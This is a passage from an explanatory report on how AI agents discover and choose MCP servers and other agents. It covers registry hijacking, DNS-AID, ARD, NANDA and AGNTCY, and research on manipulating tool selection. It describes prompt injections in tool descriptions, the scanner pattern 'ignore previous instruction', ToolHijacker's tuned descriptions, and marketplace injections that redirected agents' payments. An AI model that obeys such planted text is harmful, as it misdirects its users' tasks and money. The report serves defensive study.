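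Renaming a GitHub account creates a less visible problem, because GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one and the link in the registry appears to work. But the old account name is now free. If an attacker registers it and recreates the project, GitHub stops redirecting, and anyone who follows the link gets the attacker's version. Li and Gao counted 304 entries that an attacker could hijack this way. For 139 of them, the developer had already listed the server again under the new account, so users could find both entries and choose the wrong one.

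| Registry | Dead links | Entries open to hijacking after account deletion | Entries open to hijacking after account renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.8% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.3% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.2% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of hijack together affect about 1% of the entries in the four indexes. Li and Gao didn't hijack any of them, but counted an account name as available if GitHub replied "not found" when they looked it up. Some of the 212 accounts may still have been in the 90-day waiting period, so an attacker may have been able to claim fewer that day.

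The waiting period also makes the first hijack easy to prevent. A registry that tests its links every month would find a deleted account before anybody could register the name. A test for dead links won't reveal a renamed account, because the link still works. The registry would have to notice that the link leads to a different account and update the entry.

Li and Gao found a more direct route on mcp.so, where developers can post an example configuration for their server. The site's template has a space for a GitHub token, and some developers pasted in their own. Such a token can let whoever holds it change the developer's code. They found nine tokens among 5,659 configurations, and five still worked in July 2025. mcp.so never replied to their report, but when they repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

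The official registry may be open to a version of the account hijack. Bharti found that 71.8% of its names begin with a GitHub account name, and the documented rule lets whoever logs in to an account publish under that account's name. That would include someone who had registered an abandoned account name.

Later measurements don't show whether this happens. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server disappeared from the registry and returned, 12 of them with a different description. He could see the descriptions but not who owned the names, so he couldn't tell whether any of the 12 had changed owners. Most of the others came back identical, which suggests brief faults in copying or availability.

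*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports attempts to connect to 179 remote servers listed in the official registry and in Smithery, a commercial one. Only 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the study counted some error replies as failures, and a working server that requires a login may send one. The study also found only 29 remote servers in the official registry, which is hard to reconcile with Bharti's thousands of entries unless the study's data are much older or incomplete.

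### Scanning before installation

Li and Gao built a scanner, MCPInspect, that a user can run before installing a server. It first checks whether the link works, whether the GitHub account name is available to register and whether the project contains files. If it finds no problem, it downloads the code and runs Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known kinds of flaw, such as passing a user's text directly to a command that executes it. It then identifies the tools the server offers and checks whether any flaws are in the code that implements them.

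MCPInspect also searches the tool descriptions for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction", in many combinations of synonyms, and for labels such as "important" that tend to draw a model's attention. (Li and Gao tested separately whether models obey such text.)

The scanner flagged 833 servers in the four indexes for exploitable flaws and 18 for suspicious descriptions. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the servers flagged for flaws by hand and confirmed 37 (about 90%). They didn't measure how many flawed servers the scanner had missed. Most of the 18 suspicious servers were demonstrations, including one that teaches people about insecure servers.

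The low count doesn't show that malicious descriptions are rare. A description that avoids the listed phrases will pass, and the scanner misses tools that a program creates while it runs. Because the scanner needs source code, it could test the link to a remote service like codes.example but not the program behind it.

### A root that approves registries

If many organisations run registries, an agent must also decide which ones to trust. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a central body for this in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. They work mainly at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs China's national domain, and at Alibaba Cloud.

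In this design, a root keeps a list of approved registries. Registries admit agents and publish their details. Resolvers copy these details from the approved registries and answer searches. The root's list can stay short because it doesn't include individual agents.

An agent's full name combines the identifier it already has with the suffix of its registry:

```text
full name = normalised identifier + "." + registry suffix

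codes.example + atiagent.cn  ->  codes.example.atiagent.cn
```

The identifier can be a domain, a DID, a platform's account number or the fingerprint of a public key. "Normalised" means that the registry rewrites the identifier in a form the domain name system accepts. The suffix identifies the registry that admitted the agent, and a caller can look up that registry on the root's list. Because the name depends on the registry, an agent that moves to another registry gets a new name and may lose the reputation attached to the old one.

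Registration follows much the same steps as in ANS, from the domain test to the two certificates and the entry in a transparency log. The registry also converts the agent's description to a standard format and forms the agent's full name. Each entry has an expiry date, and resolvers are supposed to leave out expired and revoked agents.

If a registry turns out to be malicious or an attacker takes it over, the root broadcasts a revocation to the resolvers, which can then drop the whole registry at once, including its honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say the root validates registries before admitting them, but they don't say what a registry has to prove. This is a large gap in the design, since a bad registry could admit any number of bad agents.

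A prototype tested with Alibaba Cloud's agent platform took 58 milliseconds on average to complete a registration, and 99% of registrations took no more than 153 milliseconds. Searches took 25 milliseconds on average. The system handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. A real operator would wait longer than these times, because new DNS records can take minutes to reach the computers that check them.

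Zhang and colleagues tested only speed and capacity. They didn't try to register a false agent, corrupt a resolver or take over a registry. Their security analysis consists of arguments from the design, and they acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still give unsafe answers or misuse tools.

### Taking an entry down

Someone who discovers a malicious server in the official registry should report it to the package store that holds the code and open an issue on the registry's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they change the entry's status to "deleted". The metadata normally remains available, so a marketplace has to notice the new status and remove its own copy. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* expects marketplaces to copy the registry about once an hour. It recommends that they keep each server's status up to date and says they "may prefer" to drop deleted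 servers, but requires neither.

In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a participant worried that under this arrangement a dangerous server could remain on offer because one marketplace is slow, even if the maintainers act within minutes.

According to the project's FAQ in mid-2026, publishers still couldn't delete their own server entries. A copy of the project's code on GitCode shows that an entry can instead be marked "deprecated" with a short message, which might name the server that replaces it.

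Removal of any kind is rare. Of the 19,099 servers that Bharti observed over 89 days, only 133 were missing at the end, and he doesn't know how many of those the maintainers had taken down.

### How long a bad entry stays dangerous

Suppose an attacker buys the lapsed domain codes.example and starts collecting shipment records through the old entry. For a company that already uses the service, the danger lasts for the sum of four delays:

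```text
exposure = time to detect
         + time to delist
         + time for marketplaces to update their copies
         + time until the company's software checks again
```

A company that hasn't yet found the service is safe after the first three, if it searches only marketplaces that have dropped the entry. The following table adds up the delays for two imaginary cases. The weekly and monthly sweeps come from Bharti's cost estimates, and the hourly copy from the registry's documentation. The other values are assumptions, because the project doesn't promise a response time and companies set their own schedules.

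| Delay, at worst | Careful case | Loose case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 7 days (weekly sweep) | 30 days (monthly sweep) |
| Delist | 1 day | 7 days |
| Update marketplace copies | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Company checks again | 1 day | 30 days |
| Total | 9 days and 1 hour | 74 days |

Copying takes up very little of the total in the careful case. If every marketplace updated its copy instantly, the company would gain only one hour. Checking the entries more often would help far more.

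The table is also optimistic because it assumes that the first sweep after the takeover finds the problem. If sweeps happen every *L* days and each has a chance *p* of finding the problem, the average time to detection is *L* × (1/*p* − 1/2) days. With weekly sweeps, that is 3.5 days if every sweep succeeds, 10.5 days if each has a 50% chance, and 66.5 days if each has a 10% chance.

The formula assumes each sweep has an independent chance of finding the problem. But a scanner that applies the same rules to the same text will give the same result every week, so if it misses the problem once, it will keep missing it. The text of the codes.example entry hasn't changed, so a sweep of descriptions would never detect the new owner. Somebody would have to notice the change in the domain's registration or the server's behaviour.

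An expiry date would limit some of these cases. If publishers had to prove control again every 90 days, an entry that nobody maintained would lapse within that time. Expiry wouldn't stop the buyer of codes.example, who controls the domain and could renew the entry.

Delisting also leaves the server itself running. *Exposed by Design* (2026) located about 640 live MCP servers in July 2026 by searching eleven sources, including registries, certificate logs, code-sharing sites and internet-wide scanners. An agent that finds a server outside the registry may never see that the registry has marked it "deleted".

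The last delay in the sum may never end. If the freight company had installed a helper package from codes.example, a later change in the registry wouldn't remove it from the company's computers. A company that keeps one fixed version will go on running it, even if that version is malicious. Li and Gao point out that a common launch command with the "latest" tag fetches the newest version from npm each time it runs. This would deliver a repaired version or a malicious update equally fast.

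The registry's interface, which marketplaces can also adopt, returns the status of a single version. The freight company's software could look up every installed server each morning and stop any that the maintainers had deleted.

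## Finding an agent by what it can do

DNS can only look up a domain by its name, not by what its owner can do. The freight agent needs customs codes but doesn't yet have a name to look up.

*DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams et al., 2026) distinguishes callers that know the exact agent, callers that know only the organisation that runs it, and callers that know only the ability they need. Its proposal, DNS-AID, serves callers that know the agent or the organisation, and leaves searches by ability, such as "who can classify goods for customs?", to outside directories. The freight agent therefore needs a directory, although DNS-AID could help once the directory has supplied a domain.

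### Records on the operator's own domain

An operator can already publish an Agent Card at a fixed address on its own domain, but a caller has to know the domain first. dri.es' *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* describes the same problem with a catalog of a personal website's services, because an agent that has never heard of the site doesn't know to look there.

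DNS-AID moves part of the description into DNS itself. A record for the customs classifier might look like this:

```text
classifier.codes.example. 3600 IN SVCB 1 . (
    alpn="a2a" port=443 ipv4hint=192.0.2.1
    well-known=agent-card.json
    cap-sha256=<hash of the agent's description> )
```

The number 3600 is how many seconds other computers may keep a copy. The remaining fields give the protocol, the address, the file name of the card and a hash of the agent's description. A caller must reject a downloaded description whose hash doesn't match.

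If the freight agent knows only the company, it looks up `_index._agents.codes.example` instead. The answer points to the company's list of agents. The freight agent downloads the list, picks an agent and looks up that agent's record. Mozley and colleagues leave the format of the list to other standards. They note that somebody could build a search service by collecting such lists from many domains.

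They recommend signing the records with DNSSEC but don't require it. A signature matters most for the company's list, because the caller uses the DNS record to find the server that holds the list, then checks that server's certificate. An attacker who can alter unsigned DNS answers could send the caller to their own server, which would pass the check with its own valid certificate.

Even a signed record shows only that someone in control of the domain published it. Mozley and colleagues warn that an authentic record may lead to a malicious agent, or to a description that contains a prompt injection. The record may also be out of date. Signing doesn't solve the problem of "dangling" entries, which point to a rented cloud server that now belongs to someone else, because the owner's DNS software would go on signing a forgotten record. Tech Times (2026) claims that signed records do solve it,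 but the draft makes no such claim. An optional TLSA record would help more because it ties the server to one certificate, as the fingerprint in ANS's Silver check does, and the server's new tenant wouldn't have the matching private key.

The hash lets callers detect a changed description if an intruder breaks into the web server at codes.example but not into its DNS account. An intruder in the DNS account can replace both the record and the hash. With the one-hour limit in the example, a caller might also compare an honestly updated description with the old hash and refuse a good agent.

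Looking up classifier.codes.example reveals that name to the DNS resolver that handles the caller's lookups and to anyone watching unencrypted DNS traffic. Encryption hides the name from eavesdroppers but not from the resolver. Downloading a company's whole list reveals less, because the caller can search the list on its own computer.

Engineers disagree about how much information DNS should hold about an agent. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) presents a rival design, AID, whose record holds little more than an address, a protocol and a login hint. Agent Community, which maintains AID and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that changeable details such as skills and prices belong in cards or registries. It considers DNS a good starting point because DNS works even for agents without a web server. DNS-AID's fuller records can save callers a request, but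 operators must keep another copy of the details current.

DNS-AID has prominent backers but little visible use. Tech Times reports that the Linux Foundation accepted it as a project in May 2026, with Cloudflare and GoDaddy among the founding supporters, and that the network company Infoblox released a product built on it in June. Socket's page on the reference software, *dns-aid*, showed 106 downloads in a week around August. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a single one could serve a large company. The specification is still an individual draft, which expires on 28 November 2026.

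### Searching across registries with ARD

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed standard for the kind of search that DNS-AID leaves out. The *ARD Specification* reached version 0.91 in August 2026 and is still marked "Proposal". Its three authors include engineers from Google and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Most models choose a tool by reading the descriptions of all the tools available to them. That works for five tools, but thousands of descriptions would fill a model's context window. ARD moves the search to a separate service, and the model reads only the few results it returns.

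To take part, the operator of codes.example publishes a catalog at /.well-known/ai-catalog.json. An entry in the catalog might look like this:

```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:codes.example:trade:classifier",
  "displayName": "Customs Code Finder",
  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "https://codes.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "Find the customs code for a cotton shirt",
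    "Classify these goods for import"
  ]
}
```

The type shows that the address leads to an A2A card. Other types cover MCP servers, skills and further catalogs. The sample queries are optional and, according to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, help a registry match the entry to requests from people and agents. Version 0.91 also lets publishers borrow terms from other vocabularies. For example, a customs association could define a term for the countries whose tariffs an agent covers, and registries that recognise the term could search by it.

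ARD links an entry to its publisher by including the publisher's domain in the identifier, so no central authority has to assign names. But anyone can write "codes.example" in a catalog file, and the *AI Catalog* format on which ARD builds allows a catalog to be hosted at any web address. The domain in the identifier is good evidence of the publisher only if the registry fetched the entry from codes.example or verified it in some other way. Entries can also include a "trust manifest", which Google describes as a cryptographic layer for proving that an agent is authentic.

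Registries index the catalogs and answer searches. The freight agent would send a request like this to a registry:

```json
{
  "query": { "text": "assign customs codes to products" },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 3
}
```

The "federation" setting controls whether other registries take part. According to the client guide from Agentic Resource Discovery, "auto" tells the registry to merge in results from other registries, while "referrals" tells it to return their addresses so that the caller can query them itself. With "none", the caller gets neither. The reply might be:

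```json
{
  "results": [{
    "identifier": "urn:air:codes.example:trade:classifier",
    "displayName": "Customs Code Finder",
    "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
    "url": "https://codes.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
    "score": 95,
    "source": "https://registry.example/api/v1/"
  }],
  "referrals": [{
    "identifier": "urn:air:trade.example:registry",
    "type": "application/ai-registry",
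    "url": "https://search.trade.example/search"
  }]
}
```

The score of 95 measures how well the entry matches the search. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), an assessment by a research site on software interfaces, praises the rule against treating the score as a measure of trust. The rule is sensible because the operator writes both the description and the sample queries, so an agent that can't classify anything could still score 95 if its entry is written to match the search.

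A registry may hold an old copy of the entry, and an intruder who controls the registry could return the right name with the wrong address. The freight agent can catch both problems by fetching the catalog from codes.example and comparing the two entries. This check fails if an intruder controls the operator's website, because registries will copy the altered catalog the next time they fetch it. A signature on the catalog doesn't help either if callers get the public key from the same website.

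An ARD search is a sentence in ordinary language, so it shows the registry fairly clearly what the caller is doing. In "auto" mode, the registry has to pass at least the substance of the search to other registries, which the caller may never have heard of. With "referrals", the caller can choose which of those registries to ask, but it contacts them directly and so also reveals its network address.

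Few operators had published catalogs by mid-2026. API Evangelist tried 43,834 domains and reached 37,751. By 31 July it had found nine publishers, about one for every 4,200 domains reached. The domains came mainly from its own list of companies that offer software interfaces, so the rate across the whole web is probably lower. Four of the nine catalogs passed ARD's official test, but API Evangelist judged none of them fully conformant. Two failed because their identifiers began with "urn:ai", the correct form until the project changed it to "urn:air".

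API Evangelist also queried four reference registries and found that every referral led to another index run by the same operator, so a freight agent that followed one would have asked the same organisation twice. These figures need some caution because API Evangelist's longer report on this research, *The ARD Standard* (2026), discloses that it was generated by AI from open data. However, the site publishes the catalogs behind its grades, so readers can check the grades.

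Some large companies have built ARD into products. Hugging Face offers a search tool that covers thousands of skills, applications and MCP servers, though at launch the company had not yet closely integrated it with the federation settings. Microsoft describes an "agent finder" at GitHub that searches either a curated public catalog or a company's private registry. In June 2026, Google promised to support ARD in its agent platform "in the coming months".

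### NANDA and its signed facts

An ARD entry consists mostly of the operator's own claims. NANDA (Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture) is meant to give callers claims that somebody else has signed. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025), written partly by NANDA's developers, describes an index with a website for people and an interface for programs.

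The freight agent would send the index filters, perhaps for agents in the trade category that hold a certificate from a customs association. The index returns the matching agents with their AgentFacts, records of who each agent is and what it can do. If a chosen agent uses a different protocol from the caller, a separate program called the NANDA Adapter translates between them.

Wang and colleagues want each claim in AgentFacts to be a verifiable credential, a statement that an issuer signs and anyone can check with the issuer's public key. The operator of codes.example couldn't forge a certificate from the customs association without the association's private key. But companies can also act as issuers, so the operator might present a valid credential from its own parent company. A record may also include the operator's own labels for its agent's content. A filter for "certified" agents would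 therefore be weak unless it also specified acceptable issuers.

When an issuer withdraws a credential, it updates a public status list, typically a long string of ones and zeros with one position for each credential. Callers download the whole string and look up the position they need, so the issuer doesn't learn which agent they are checking. A caller that skips this step will keep accepting a withdrawn credential, because its signature remains valid.

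An intruder in the index could hide agents or return old records, but couldn't sign new credentials. Theft of an issuer's key would do more damage, because every false claim signed with that key would pass the check. Wang and colleagues also propose that groups of issuers vouch for one another across industries, which would spread the damage to any group that accepted the compromised issuer.

NANDA's designers also want to limit how much a lookup reveals. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes its approach as privacy-preserving "dual-path discovery". If a third party keeps a copy of an agent's facts, a caller can read that copy instead of contacting the operator. The operator of codes.example then doesn't learn that the freight company is considering its service, though the third party might. This second path does less to hide the original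 search, because a caller who wants an index to filter agents by ability has to tell it which ability to look for.

*NANDA Quilt of Registries and Verified AgentFacts* claims that prototype routers store and invalidate AgentFacts in 50 to 200 milliseconds "at a 10-billion-lookup/s scale". That is more than one lookup a second for every person alive, so it seems unlikely that a prototype handled that much traffic. Even 200 milliseconds would be short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond. The figures also don't measure whether a search finds an agent that can do the job.

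### AGNTCY's distributed directory

Whoever runs a central index can see every search and remove any entry. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, instead spreads its Agent Directory Service over many computers. Singh and colleagues, who include people from AGNTCY and NANDA, describe how the service works.

The operator of codes.example first writes a record in a standard format that lists the agent's skills separately from its costs and requirements. It signs the record and uploads it to a store. The record's address is a hash of its contents, so every store that holds the same record uses the same address. The directory then needs two kinds of entry, one from skills to hashes and one from hashes to stores:

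```text
customs classification  ->  sha256:7c1e..., sha256:a94b...
sha256:7c1e...          ->  store-a.example, store-b.example
```

A distributed hash table divides these entries among the participating computers, or nodes. AGNTCY extends a design called Kademlia, in which every node and every entry has a long binary number. To measure the distance between two numbers, Kademlia writes a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and reads the result as a number. The nodes closest to an entry store it. With four-digit numbers, the calculation looks like this:

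```text
entry 1011

node 1001   difference 0010 =  2   (stores the entry)
node 1110   difference 0101 =  5
node 0010   difference 1001 =  9
node 0111   difference 1100 = 12
```

The freight agent's directory software queries the closest node it knows about, which returns a list of closer nodes. It repeats this until it reaches the nodes that hold the entry. Each step removes at least one differing digit from the front of the number, so a search among a million nodes needs only about 20 steps.

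When the freight agent searches for "customs classification", it gets back a list of hashes. It looks up where to download each record, fetches the records and compares their details on its own computer. If two stores hold the record for codes.example, it can use whichever responds faster.

This arrangement limits what a dishonest store can do, because changing a record also changes its hash, and the caller will notice. But if the operator lies about the agent's skills, the false record will still have a valid hash and signature. An old record also still matches its hash after the operator publishes a new one, so a node with outdated entries can send callers to an agent's former address.

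Leaving out an entry is easier. A node that holds the list for "customs classification" can drop codes.example from it, and the hashes that remain will all be valid. An attacker could run many nodes with numbers close to that entry and control most of the answers. Singh and colleagues describe a "secure mode" in which nodes accept only approved peers and check their certificates. This would make the attack harder, but somebody would have to decide who may join.

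The directory also relies on Sigstore, a public service for signing software, for the signatures that link each record to its producer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Sigstore is partly centralised, and suggest also recording the signatures on a blockchain so that callers don't have to rely on Sigstore alone.

The nodes that handle a search learn which skill the caller wants, but they don't need to see its other requirements because the caller's computer does the detailed comparison. Searching by a broad skill category reveals less than the sentence an ARD registry receives, but the caller must download and sort through more records.

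The two systems can work together. AGNTCY (2026) presents ARD as a contract for search that leaves storage and routing to others, and offers its own directory for both. The freight agent could then send an ordinary ARD request without knowing that the registry uses a distributed table. The registry would again receive the whole sentence.

### False, stale and missing results

The table compares the four designs from the freight agent's side. The ARD entries apply when the agent relies on one registry and doesn't fetch the original catalog.

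| | DNS-AID | ARD | NANDA Index | AGNTCY directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the caller sends | The name of an agent or organisation | A task in ordinary language, with optional filters | Filters on abilities and credentials | A skill |
| Who answers | The domain's DNS servers, usually through a resolver | A registry, sometimes with results from others | The index | The nodes that store the skill's entry |
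| What comes back | An address, a protocol and a hash | Ranked entries and referrals | AgentFacts records | Hashes, then places to download the records |
| The operator lies about its ability | The record still verifies | The entry may rank first | The lie passes unless the caller requires a credential from an issuer that tested the agent | The hash and signature still match |
| The entry is out of date | Callers may use it until their copy expires, or longer if the operator forgets to change it | It remains until the registry updates its copy | A withdrawn credential passes if the caller skips the status list | The old record still matches its hash |
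| Someone withholds the entry | The lookup fails, so the caller notices | The caller sees only the other results | The caller sees only the other results | The caller sees only the other results |
| Who learns what the caller wants | The resolver, and eavesdroppers if the traffic is unencrypted | The registry, and others that help answer | The index | The nodes that handle the search |
| Most damaging single break-in | The operator's DNS account | The registry, which can misdirect all its callers | A widely accepted issuer | The operator's signing account, or enough nodes to control a skill's entry |
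| Status in 2026 | Individual draft with an early product | Proposal with several working services | Research project with an index and prototypes | Open-source software that can also serve ARD searches |

The freight agent can check a result it receives, but it can't tell from a list of three classifiers whether a better one was left out. A transparency log can confirm the entries in the list, but not that the list is complete. DNSSEC comes closest to solving this, because a signed domain can prove that a name doesn't exist, so a resolver can't falsely report that classifier.codes.example is missing. But this only helps a caller that already knows the name.

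Asking a second directory helps if a different organisation runs it and collects its entries independently. Two marketplaces that copy the same registry will have the same gaps. Asking more directories also means that more strangers learn about the search, but the freight company has the most control over what the search reveals. It can have its agent search for "customs classification" and hold back the product list until it has chosen a service. Without such a rule, an agent that writes its own searches might include the names of unreleased products to get a better match.

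## How the choice between candidates can be manipulated

A search may give the freight agent several customs classifiers to choose from, and usually its only information about them is what their sellers wrote. The choice typically has two stages. In retrieval, search software compares the request with every description in the directory and passes on the closest few. In selection, a language model reads those few and picks one. A seller can influence both stages just by changing the wording of its description.

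Suppose the directory holds these two descriptions:

```text
codes.example
Assigns EU customs codes to products described in English.
Accepts up to 100 products per request.

tariffs.example
The world-class customs classifier that freight teams love.
Accepts up to 25 products per request.
```

The freight company wants codes for 40 products from a single request, so only codes.example is suitable. The second description is ordinary sales copy and gives the agent no instructions. Even so, experiments suggest that it would sometimes lead an agent to choose the wrong service.

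### Reaching the shortlist

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, explain how a typical retriever works. It converts the request and each description into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It then scores each description, often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and passes the *k* highest-scoring descriptions to the model. With invented vectors of only two numbers each, the calculation looks like this:

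```text
score = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

request          q = (3, 1)
codes.example    d = (2, 1)   score = 7 / (3.16 × 2.24) = 0.99
tariffs.example  d = (1, 2)   score = 5 / (3.16 × 2.24) = 0.71
```

Here the slogan lowers the score of tariffs.example because it has little to do with the task. If *k* is 5 and five other entries score above 0.71, the model won't receive the tariffs.example entry, however persuasive the slogan is.

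A seller can raise its score by rewriting its description. *MCP-38* lists descriptions packed with hundreds of common search terms or worded to match the vectors of frequent requests. This is hard to distinguish from good practice, because an honest seller should also use its customers' words. ARD has a field for sample queries for that reason.

### Winning the pick

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025, later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues took public benchmark requests that each came with one suitable tool. They added a copy of the tool, edited only the copy's description, and recorded which one the model called.

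Even when two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first-listed tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every later test in both orders. When they added a sentence to one tool's description, calling the tool the most effective and urging models to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Claiming that the tool was "actively maintained" produced a ratio of 4.3 to 1, and combining several edits produced 12 to 1.

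Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, responded about as strongly to the urging (7.8 to 1) but much less to the claim that the tool was maintained (1.8 to 1). Famous company names made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose a tool but had almost no effect on Qwen.

*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one manipulated MCP server against five others that did the same job. A random choice would pick the manipulated server for one request in six. The tests covered eight kinds of server and five models, with ten requests per server. When the manipulated server's description began with a claim to be the best in the world, the models chose it for every request in almost all settings.

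They also had GPT-4o write subtler advertising and revise it repeatedly to make it less noticeable. Descriptions that posed as expert recommendations won at least 95% of requests on four models, but only 22.5% on GPT-4o. When other models judged the descriptions, they flagged 37.5% of the blunt ones as suspicious. These models flagged no more than 5% of the revised advertising, a lower rate than the 10% for unedited descriptions.

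The advantage may shrink when most sellers exaggerate. With six manipulated servers and two plain ones, three of the five models chose a plain server every time. That test covered only servers that tell the time.

Agent Cards have the same weakness. In trials reported in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), two models chose the agent with the shorter name 96.7% of the time, the one with the longer description 89.6% of the time, and the one with the more positive description about 98% of the time.

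### An entry written for both stages

Shi and colleagues built ToolHijacker, an attack that targets both retrieval and selection. The attacker can't see the target's model, retriever or directory, or users' exact requests, so they build a stand-in from other models and a few sample requests, and use it to tune a tool's description. One part of the description is meant to match the requests, and the other to get the tool selected.

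Without the attack, GPT-4o chose a suitable tool for every request from a library of 199 tools, and for 98% of requests from a library of 9,650. With one hostile entry added, it chose that entry for 96% and 85% of requests. Shi and colleagues also tested the parts separately on one task:

| Text in the description | Reached the top five | Chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
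| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

Cruder attacks, such as a bare command to choose the tool, got the attacker's tool chosen in at most 32% of requests on GPT-4o, largely because the retriever seldom passed that tool to the model. A directory's search function therefore filters out some crude attacks by accident, but not an attack written to be retrieved.

### Results on 2026 models

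All eight models in the ToolHijacker tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models might choose differently. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a replication. As a preliminary check, it reused two of Faghih and colleagues' edits on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and both edits still raised the edited tool's share.

Wang preregistered the main experiment, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each trial offered two tools, in both orders. Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise to one tool's description raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points on nano and 43 on mini. Adding a checkable specification instead raised it by 28 and 40 points, so neither model gave the specification more weight than the praise.

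Praise also sometimes led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the required language or region. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. In one case similar to the freight company's, the user wants to invite 40 people to a meeting, but one calendar tool accepts only 5. Nano chose that tool in 5% of trials without praise and 35% with it, while mini never chose it.

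In less formal tests, five models all favoured a sales-heavy description over a neutral one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the sales-heavy one in 68% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95%. List order also affected the choice. When the listings were identical, nano and mini chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second, whereas Claude favoured the second.

The direction of the older finding therefore holds, but its ratios shouldn't be applied to current models. Wang's preregistered results cover two small models and lists of two tools, and they are provisional until independent raters check the wording of the praise. They also don't show whether ToolHijacker would still work, because none of Wang's sellers tuned their text against a model.

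### Why honest sellers exaggerate too

Wang estimates that the full set of praise multiplied a tool's odds of being nano's choice by about 23. With two equally good sellers, the shares would be:

```text
neither praises     50% and 50%
only one praises    23 / (23 + 1) = 96%, and 4%
both praise         50% and 50%
```

Adding praise gains a seller about 46 percentage points of the traffic, whether or not the other seller does the same. If both add it, they split the traffic equally again but have each paid for the copy, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, adding praise is profitable unless it costs more than 92% of the value of a seller's equal share of the traffic, and a few adjectives cost almost nothing. The operator of codes.example would be under pressure to write like tariffs.example just to keep its customers.

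### Agents that buy from agents

Sellers may also have agents that answer questions and make offers. To study such markets, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulation at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 invented businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. They scored each purchase as follows:

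```text
utility = value × fit − price
```

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price. If 40 customs codes cost $20 on average, their value is $40. An agent that pays $18 for a suitable service scores 22, and one that pays $15 for an unsuitable service scores −15.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total when the simulation gave them the three best matches directly, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Returning 100 search results instead of 3 reduced the total by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

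Bansal and colleagues then gave some businesses prompt injections, fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Because resistance varied widely between models available in the same year, a company can't assume that its own agent is resistant.

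Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. Position in the search results hardly affected the leading models' choices, perhaps because they could talk to sellers before choosing. Position mattered more in the tool lists studied by Faghih and colleagues and by Wang.

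Taking the first offer rewards sellers for answering quickly, which is harmless if all the offers are equally good. If they differ, tariffs.example could beat codes.example just by answering first, without praising itself. The buyer's software could instead hold all offers until a deadline and show them to the model together. Answering sooner would then give a seller no advantage, though the order in which the software lists the offers might matter.

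### Where advertising becomes deception

A fake award is clearly deceptive whether a person or a model reads it, and hidden text that instructs a model to choose one seller is clearly an attack. Praise is harder to classify. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts exaggerated claims, unsupported performance figures and phrases such as "industry-leading" as ranking manipulation. Wang treats praise that can't be checked as normal sales copy. Faghih and colleagues see the same edits as both an opportunity for developers and a weakness that sellers can exploit.

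Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and collected 310 valid Agent Cards. Two people labelled 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent and stated that the agent should be the top recommendation whenever someone asked for such tools. Although the labellers used the same written criteria, they initially disagreed about whether ten of the cards were benign or suspicious.

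Wang's models didn't discount sellers' boasts, so boasting to them can't be defended on the grounds that businesses have always done it and buyers know to discount it. A seller who knows this and adds slogans to win jobs it can't do is exploiting a flaw in the reader, even if no sentence is false. Wang cites US Federal Trade Commission guidance on endorsements and search advertising, but leaves open whether it applies to descriptions written for agents.

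### Defences and their costs

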